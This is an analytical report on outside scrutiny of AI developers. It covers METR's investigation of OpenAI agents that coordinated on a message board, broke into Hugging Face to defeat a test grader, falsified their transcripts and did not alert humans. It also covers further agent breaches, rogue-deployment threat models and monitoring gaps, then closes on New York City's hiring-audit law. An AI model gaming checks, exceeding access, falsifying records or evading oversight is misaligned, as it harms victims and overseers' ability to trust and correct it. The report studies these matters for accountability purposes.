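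| Main progress | A partial draft without confident conclusions | Approximate times for events, and the authors of some messages | The history of the agents' joint projects, and proof that some records were false |

The 1.2 million entries contained just over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split most of the files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The transcripts recorded each agent's actions and its unedited reasoning. The outside researchers spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

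OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers used the same logic as the hospital studies to find out how much this search had missed. They took messages from the board and checked how many of the messages' authors appeared in the transcripts.

During the second visit, the researchers drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen were about the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could identify who wrote only three of them. OpenAI searched again and identified who wrote six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and identified who wrote 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts, which the investigation had relied on until the middle of August, covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

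On 3 August, the researchers had proposed collecting a broader set of records. They had also offered to go ahead without those records if they could describe the gap in their report, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take too long. After the second draft described the gap, OpenAI assembled nearly 1,200 transcripts using a much simpler rule. The rule included every ExploitGym run by either model in the period if its transcript mentioned the main message board.

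Wijk and colleagues then repeated their test on the full set. Of 100 random messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one unexplained message in 100, the 95% upper bound on the unexplained share is about 4.7%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the researchers estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

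This test covers only agents that used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the selection rule would miss any that misbehaved alone. The 1,300 transcripts therefore show what happened among agents that found one another, but they cannot show how often OpenAI's agents break rules.

On the third visit, the researchers also learned that "PHASEONE", a word in the messages that they had taken for a stage of some project, was an agent's name. It usually belonged to an agent that had sent hundreds of work assignments to others. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed a false command or result. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such entries. All the ones they found were small, obvious tests, but a report based only on the planned two days would have left them out of its answer to the question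 about concealment.

Agents might also have altered the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the surrounding systems that they could have edited or deleted messages. The researchers thought it unlikely that this had affected the copy much, but they could not rule it out.

### Two accounts of the same attack

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Other agents were the only witnesses to most of what happened. The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but usually carried on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that tried.

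OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, but their reasoning assumed that the software would also check how they had obtained each one, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

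If the agents' only goal had been to get the answers, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by hiding the answers better. But agents trying to get past an examiner that did not exist would still have had a reason to attack, however well the answers were hidden.

OpenAI's report also covers some points that the researchers could not. OpenAI reviewed records from the research model's training and found that cheating had increased as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as common, but serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, had increased sharply. OpenAI also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

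Outsiders have to take these findings on trust, along with OpenAI's claim that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if that claim is true, it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what had gone wrong in this one. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

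The two reports also seem to contradict each other about the falsified records. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues describe false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The reports may be describing different logs or different runs. They came out on the same day, and the researchers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. Checking its claims was also outside their scope, so nobody had to reconcile the two accounts before publication.

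Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents. The outside report partly fills this gap by explaining that the instructions allowed only the intended method and warned the agents that any other would fail. This makes it harder to argue that the agents misunderstood their task.

Neither report explains the decisions OpenAI's staff made before the attack. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's and complained that the company had shown little reflection on its decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

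### Analysis by one of the models involved

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to get through 1,300 of them. The researchers had six days on site, so they did most of the reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that about 5% of the agents had run on.

The researchers had the model read every transcript and list the passages relevant to each kind of behaviour they were interested in, such as deceiving humans. They ran 12 of these searches on the full set. Other copies of the model then followed up the results and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the model. They did not have time to read much of the output from some searches.

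The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The search for falsified records missed a case involving the agent that founded the message board. Results also depended on how the model interpreted its instructions. One search found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

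More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the plan.

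The researchers also could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They saw no specific instance of it, and Cotra told Axios that they did not believe it had happened but could not confirm this.

They could have measured some of these errors by planting invented examples of misconduct in the transcripts and counting how many the model found. It would also have been useful to check the transcripts with a model from another developer. That might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor, but an open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own computers. Both checks would have taken time, and Wijk and colleagues argue that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

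The reader model's tendency to excuse the agents matters most for the reassuring findings. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people, and OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. This finding depends heavily on the model's reading, so it is much less secure than the finding that agents falsified transcripts, which anyone with access can confirm by looking at the false entries.

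### Who could change the report

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the researchers estimate was worth about $400,000. METR used this access for the analysis, so it was not income in the ordinary sense. It still made the investigation depend on OpenAI, which controlled how fast the researchers could work. By the last visit, the company had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

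OpenAI's influence over the text was more direct. The researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public, which covered almost everything they had learned. OpenAI commented on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. In response, the researchers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages.

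As a partial safeguard under the agreement, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers what kind of information OpenAI had removed. The report opens with a statement on whether anything important was removed without such a notice, and the researchers say nothing was. Some of the marked gaps are substantial. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in public, so the rest had to be paraphrased or cut. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

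Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this pressure affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

Assessors rarely say this, and it helps readers decide how far to trust each part of the report. The pressure was all towards a milder report. Findings that embarrass OpenAI stayed in despite it, but reassuring passages and anything that depends on emphasis call for more caution.

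Some critics concluded that the investigation was not independent at all. OpenAI had chosen the dates, restricted the questions, supplied the evidence and the main tool for analysing it, and kept the right to edit the result. It could also decide whether to invite METR back. They added that OpenAI still got public credit for bringing in outsiders. One argued that the researchers should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI would not let them study the earlier period, when agents began to coordinate.

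Critics also objected to the researchers' lack of access to the research model. Without the model, the researchers could not rerun the agents under slightly different conditions to test why they had joined the attack. OpenAI said it had locked the model away after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the most direct experiments.

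The researchers call the exercise an excellent precedent and argue that bringing outsiders in early is very valuable, even on these terms. OpenAI was still investigating when they arrived. It gave them over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and it kept supplying data when they pointed out gaps. Its staff also answered their questions during a busy period.

The return visits support part of this defence. A company intent on concealment could have let the second draft stand, with its admission that most of the evidence was missing. OpenAI instead confirmed the gap with a larger sample and then helped to fill it. Withdrawing would also have deprived the public of the evidence about the agents' motive and the falsified records, which OpenAI's own report does not present in the same form. But other companies can also see from this precedent that they can have outsiders study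 their AI in great detail while keeping their managers' decisions out of view.

Others wanted investigations that companies could not refuse. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI cited METR's findings in calling for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. Such an agency could set its own questions and dates, as crash investigators do in aviation, where airlines don't decide whether there is an inquiry.

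### METR's proposal for investigations after incidents

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its own plan for such inquiries. Under the plan, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AI companies would keep systematic records of cases in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such cases in an assessment of four companies published in May.

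The first part of an investigation would cover what happened, much as the seven questions did, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The second part would cover the causes. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause. The table compares what METR wanted with what its researchers got.

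| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts, or have access to the environments | Nearly complete transcripts for agents on the message board, by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
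| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain models without parts of the data, to see what caused the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judge the company's planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with about four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR had allowed for narrower first investigations that would give the public basic facts quickly, and the OpenAI report fits that description. Its title calls it "brief" and it presents its answers as preliminary. Its value as a first step depends largely on whether a fuller investigation follows, because it left out the subjects that would help to prevent a repeat. OpenAI has published its own account of the training causes and its own list of fixes. An outsider would need access to the training data and the research model to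 test them.

### Incidents that no victim announced

The July attack became public promptly because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it, but not every victim is a technology company that monitors its systems closely. After the disclosure, OpenAI faced questions from journalists, demands for details from other AI executives, and a victim that had its own logs.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

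OpenAI may have taken around three months to report the breach because it was slow to find it, or because it found it sooner but was slow to tell the Australian government. These two problems call for different remedies. An outside examiner could tell them apart by checking when the breach first appeared in the company's logs, when a member of staff first read the alert, and when someone decided to contact the government.

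The breach also shows what the August investigation may have missed because its scope was narrow. The breach had already happened when Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI, but they had agreed not to ask whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. There was reason to ask at the time, since Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI had found other cases of agents escaping containment as it widened its own inquiry, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Finds Evidence It Failed to Monitor Other A.I. Agents*.

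OpenAI later published more, and by 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* (2026). The public would have learned of far fewer from victims alone, and each case may help other developers recognise the same problem.

The number 19 is harder to interpret because OpenAI decided what counted as a case, searched its own records and chose when to publish the cases it found. The concentration in May and June could mean that its agents behaved better once it tightened its controls in July. It could also mean that OpenAI searched those months most thoroughly because they led up to the attack, or that later cases were still under review. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to examine a random sample of agent runs from each month in the same way.

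The list also cannot include anything that OpenAI failed to detect. The Next Web reported on a group of accounts that edited a wiki, shared ways around its restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators removed their work. About half had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from the cloud service that OpenAI uses. Neither fact proves that the accounts were OpenAI's agents, since anyone can pick a name and many companies rent the same servers. The evidence came from the wiki's public logs, and OpenAI's monitoring had not revealed the activity. OpenAI's records of its agents' activity at the time could show whether the accounts were its own.

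## Outside assessment of whole companies: METR's reviews of frontier developers

METR's inquiry at OpenAI started from an incident, but METR has also examined frontier developers when nothing had gone wrong. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it checked how OpenAI had tested a single model, reviewed reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk, and assessed the AI agents that four companies were using internally.

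### OpenAI's testing of an open model

Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and train the model further, including for harmful purposes. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and hacking, then measured whether it reached the "High" level of risk in OpenAI's own safety policy. METR and other outsiders reviewed the method.

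OpenAI limited the review to recommendations on how to bring out the model's dangerous abilities and which further tests to run. The recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, one of OpenAI's four biology tests. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten human experts on the other three, so the ProtocolQA score could determine whether a new model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version had overstated models' scores, and OpenAI corrected the test and reran it on every model.

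OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations, while METR counted 8. More importantly, OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, which was to give clear criteria for rating a model High. It first described its decision as a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR could help improve the measurement, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the decision without knowing what score would have counted as High.

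METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its post about the review. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. The comparison was about how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence on the urgent point that was still unresolved.

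### Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic let METR read some of these reports before redaction, ask questions about them and publish a critique.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act against people's intentions in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low. METR agreed, but thought Anthropic was too confident that the model could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic's argument concerned complex tasks, but a model might not need written reasoning for a simple decision, such as recognising a test and behaving well.

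METR also assessed how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some hidden material about differences between its models, which Anthropic did. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR approved all five redactions but thought Anthropic could safely publish part of one passage.

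A reader who trusts METR therefore knows that the redacted passages do not undermine the conclusion. The check does not cover evidence that Anthropic never put in the report. In the March review, METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have published the additional information it had shared privately.

Companies can also revise a report while METR is reviewing it. An early draft of the October 2025 review listed 23 problems, but the published version had 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. The published count therefore understates how many problems METR found. In 2026 METR began publishing its review of the original report alongside an updated one, which lets readers see what changed.

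### A survey of 16 employees

In May 2026 METR published its review of another Anthropic argument, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even with three months of modest improvements to the software and tools around it.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
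3. AI research gives an early indication of what a model could do in other fields, so Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate dangerous research elsewhere either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The table combines figures from METR's March and May reviews.

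| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After Anthropic followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and Anthropic was expected to correct the claim.

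A bigger problem was that the lowest answer on the form covered too wide a range. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who each put it at 1%, but only the second group's answers would support a claim that the risk was very low. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

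Anthropic had also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. This gave people who had overrated the model a chance to reconsider, but not those who had underrated it, so any corrections were likely to make the model look safer. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard.

The survey's wording could have had a similar effect, since its title named the risk level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the label on the key table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because its experiments on programmers' productivity had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

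Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. If AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction, AI research could speed up enormously without being fully automated. METR also wanted evidence for step 3, because a model might automate some other dangerous field first.

METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research.

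The value of that absence of reports depends on how likely people were to notice. Suppose METR had begun with a probability p that the model had the ability, and that q is the chance of someone having reported it by then if it did. After months without a report, the probability becomes

p × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p × q)

If p is 10%, the probability falls to about 1% when q is 90%, but only to about 9% when q is 14%, the share of harm that hospital reporting systems captured in the 2012 study. A model that took over a whole field of research would be hard to miss, so METR's inference seems reasonable. In its March review, METR had also drawn some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. The absence of incidents is weaker evidence about sabotage, because a model that sabotaged its users' work might try to hide it.

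This evidence also came after the decision to release the model, so METR's agreement in May does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds in February.

Six months later, METR had far more access to Anthropic when it reviewed the company's next argument on the same subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

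### Four companies in one assessment

A company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, and a test timed to the release would miss that period. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, at regular intervals, and to combine the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure:

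1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning.
2. Each company also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

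METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them).

It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but did not have the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that meant they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. Agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more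 plausible within months.

### From incident reports to evidence of motive

The evidence on motive included 44 documented incidents in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. Some came from public documents, such as the system cards that companies publish with new models. Companies reported others privately to METR, and the rest were cases of agents cheating in METR's own tests.

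METR rated the incidents on two scales. *Overreach* measured how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, for example by getting around a restriction or using resources it was not meant to have. *Deceptiveness* covered what the agent did to avoid being caught, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. The ratings let METR compare incidents from different companies and quite different tasks.

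Together, the reports showed what no single report could have, that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power.

The 44 incidents, like the entries in a public incident database, do not give a failure rate. METR could calculate a rate of cheating only for its own tests, where it knew the number of runs.

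The absence of cases in which an agent sought long-term power is only modestly reassuring, because it depends on what the companies noticed and passed on, and such an agent would have more reason to hide than one that cut corners on a programming task. In October 2025 METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers, because a company's statement that it has found nothing worrying is weak evidence unless it has looked for problems.

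Here, incident reporting contributed directly to independent assurance. The companies' reports supplied much of METR's evidence about motive, and METR's tests made those reports much easier to interpret.

### Checking an argument and building one

Before METR reviews a risk report, the company chooses the risk, divides its case into claims and selects most of the evidence. METR then assesses each claim separately from the reasoning behind it, as these ratings from the updated May 2026 review show.

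| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

The method is good at exposing weak steps, which the company can then fix. But a reviewer may never consider a danger that the company left out. METR did notice that research could speed up without full automation, but only because it was willing to go beyond what Anthropic had written.

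For the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose which danger to assess and built the argument itself. It could use one company's incidents to interpret another's, and it did not have to wait for a company to publish something. This approach takes much more work and required the cooperation of four companies. It also leaves METR's own reasoning without an equivalent outside check. Most readers of METR's report cannot see the private evidence or ask questions, whereas Anthropic's reviewer could ask more than two dozen questions about a single risk report.

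Both approaches differ greatly from an ordinary financial audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. METR therefore has to judge whether an argument is convincing, and another competent reviewer might reasonably disagree.

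### What companies could remove

The terms of publication differed considerably between projects. Two later reviews of Anthropic also differed in their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much deeper access.

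| METR's work | What the company could do | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss testing, October 2025 | Approve or reject the post | Had one passage removed |
| Anthropic sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text for confidential information | Nothing |
| Anthropic sabotage review, March 2026 | Redact or veto | One minor point reworded |
| Anthropic research review, May 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions |
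| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Some supporting details removed |
| Anthropic misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions, minor rewording |
| Anthropic research assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The companies' formal powers shrank over time, but the largest redactions came in the last project. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it could tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could have helped other developers move faster. When an assessor sees more of a company's secrets, the company will want to withhold more from readers, so deeper access can produce a conclusion that is better informed but harder for readers to check.

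A veto can also affect a review without being used. METR knew in March and May 2026 that Anthropic could stop publication. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would at least have asked why if one had never appeared.

The Frontier Risk Report had no such protection. Before approving the use of its information, a company could leave the project without METR telling anyone. The four companies named in the report stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report is of little use to a customer or regulator who wants to know which is most careful.

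### Relying on the company's answers

METR could test the models itself, but it had to ask the developers for much of the other information it needed. In the October 2025 review, it gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that METR knew about any unusual feature that would substantially affect the model's relevant abilities. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning.

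A checklist makes it harder for a company to leave something out, because the company has to make a statement that may later prove false. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead, but METR might not have learned of the mistake if it had accepted the first answer.

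The interviews were less thorough because METR managed to speak to only one employee before publication. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's answers, but a single interview can expose a false answer only if the person knows the truth. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into one model than another.

Private answers could weaken METR's confidence as well as strengthen it. During the March 2026 review, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably less capable than reported. As a result, METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

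### A month of evidence in a fast-moving field

The Frontier Risk Report came out on 19 May, two months after its assessment window closed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.6 months. If the companies' internal models improved at that rate after the window closed, they could handle tasks about one and a half times as long by publication, and about five times as long by early December.

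METR's tests were also becoming outdated. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the results did not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

METR had warned that its findings would quickly become outdated, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after publication. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but its home page listed no second report on 5 December. A model's abilities can change several times in a year, so an annual assessment may be too infrequent for AI developers, even if it is enough for a company's accounts.

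### One assessor for several companies

METR did all of this work, and its projects shared evidence. In the May 2026 review, METR's own test results were one of its main reasons for accepting Anthropic's conclusion. If those tests had underestimated Opus 4.6, METR would have been too reassured when it reviewed Anthropic's argument, and it could have made the same mistake about all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. Several assessors using different tests would be less likely to all make the same mistake. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture by October 2026.

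As in the later Hugging Face investigation, METR's need for good relations with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. METR acknowledges that this was why it let companies withdraw quietly and seldom contested their redactions. One reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Omitting weak claims is good practice, but METR might have tried harder to substantiate some of them if it had not depended on the companies' goodwill.

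Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to decline to audit someone they had dated or lived with, and Gyges doubts that METR could meet a similar standard.

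These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR did find Anthropic's evidence inadequate in one published review. They matter most where METR had to use judgement, such as in deciding how deceptive an agent had been or whether a redaction was important enough to mention. A second assessor could rate the same 44 incidents without seeing METR's scores.

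## A mandatory audit with a narrow scope: New York City's hiring law

METR can examine a company's models only if the company agrees, but New York City requires some employers to bring in an outside auditor every year. Local Law 144, which was enacted in 2021 and took effect on 5 July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

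### Which tools the law covers

The law covers programs, built with machine learning or similar techniques, that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Wright's team knew of no product that replaced people in hiring altogether, so in practice the law's reach depends on the words "substantially assist". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote rules to define them. A program meets the definition only if the employer does one of three things with its score or ranking:

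- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two pharmacy chains use the same program to score applicants for jobs in Brooklyn, and combine its score with other criteria.

| | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the program's score | 40% | 40% |
| Weight of the interview | 35% | 45% |
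| Weight of references | 25% | 15% |
| Must the chain commission an audit? | Yes | No |

The score counts as much at the second chain, but its applicants get no audit. Each chain decides for itself whether the law covers it, and the second does not have to tell anyone that it considers itself exempt. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that the law does not cover an employer as long as human managers play the predominant role in its decisions.

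*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt.

The law requires employers to arrange the audit because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, so they often have neither the model nor the data that the auditor needs.

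### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must be an outside expert with no financial stake in the employer or the tool, although the employer chooses and pays her. She calculates a *selection rate* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the share of the group's applicants whom the program moves forward. She then compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

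Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the first chain, and the program puts forward 60 of the women and 90 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67.

Under a US federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the chain could publish its 0.67 and keep using the program, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

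Employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their websites. They must also tell candidates that they use such a tool and what it assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The calculation can reveal a pattern that no applicant could report, because each of the 140 rejected women sees only her own refusal.

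### What the ratio leaves untested

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the program picks good pharmacists. A program that chose applicants by lottery would be useless but have ratios close to 1. The law also doesn't require auditors to test for discrimination by age or disability, so an audit could miss a program that rejected everyone over 50 if it selected applicants of each sex and racial group at similar rates.

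The ratio also does not show who gets the job. If the program treats everyone equally but the interviewers favour men, the audit will not reveal the bias. Managers can also correct for a program's bias, so that the audit shows a disparity that is absent from the final hiring decisions. Employers don't have to publish figures for their human reviewers, so an applicant who dislikes the audit results cannot tell whether she would do better with a person.

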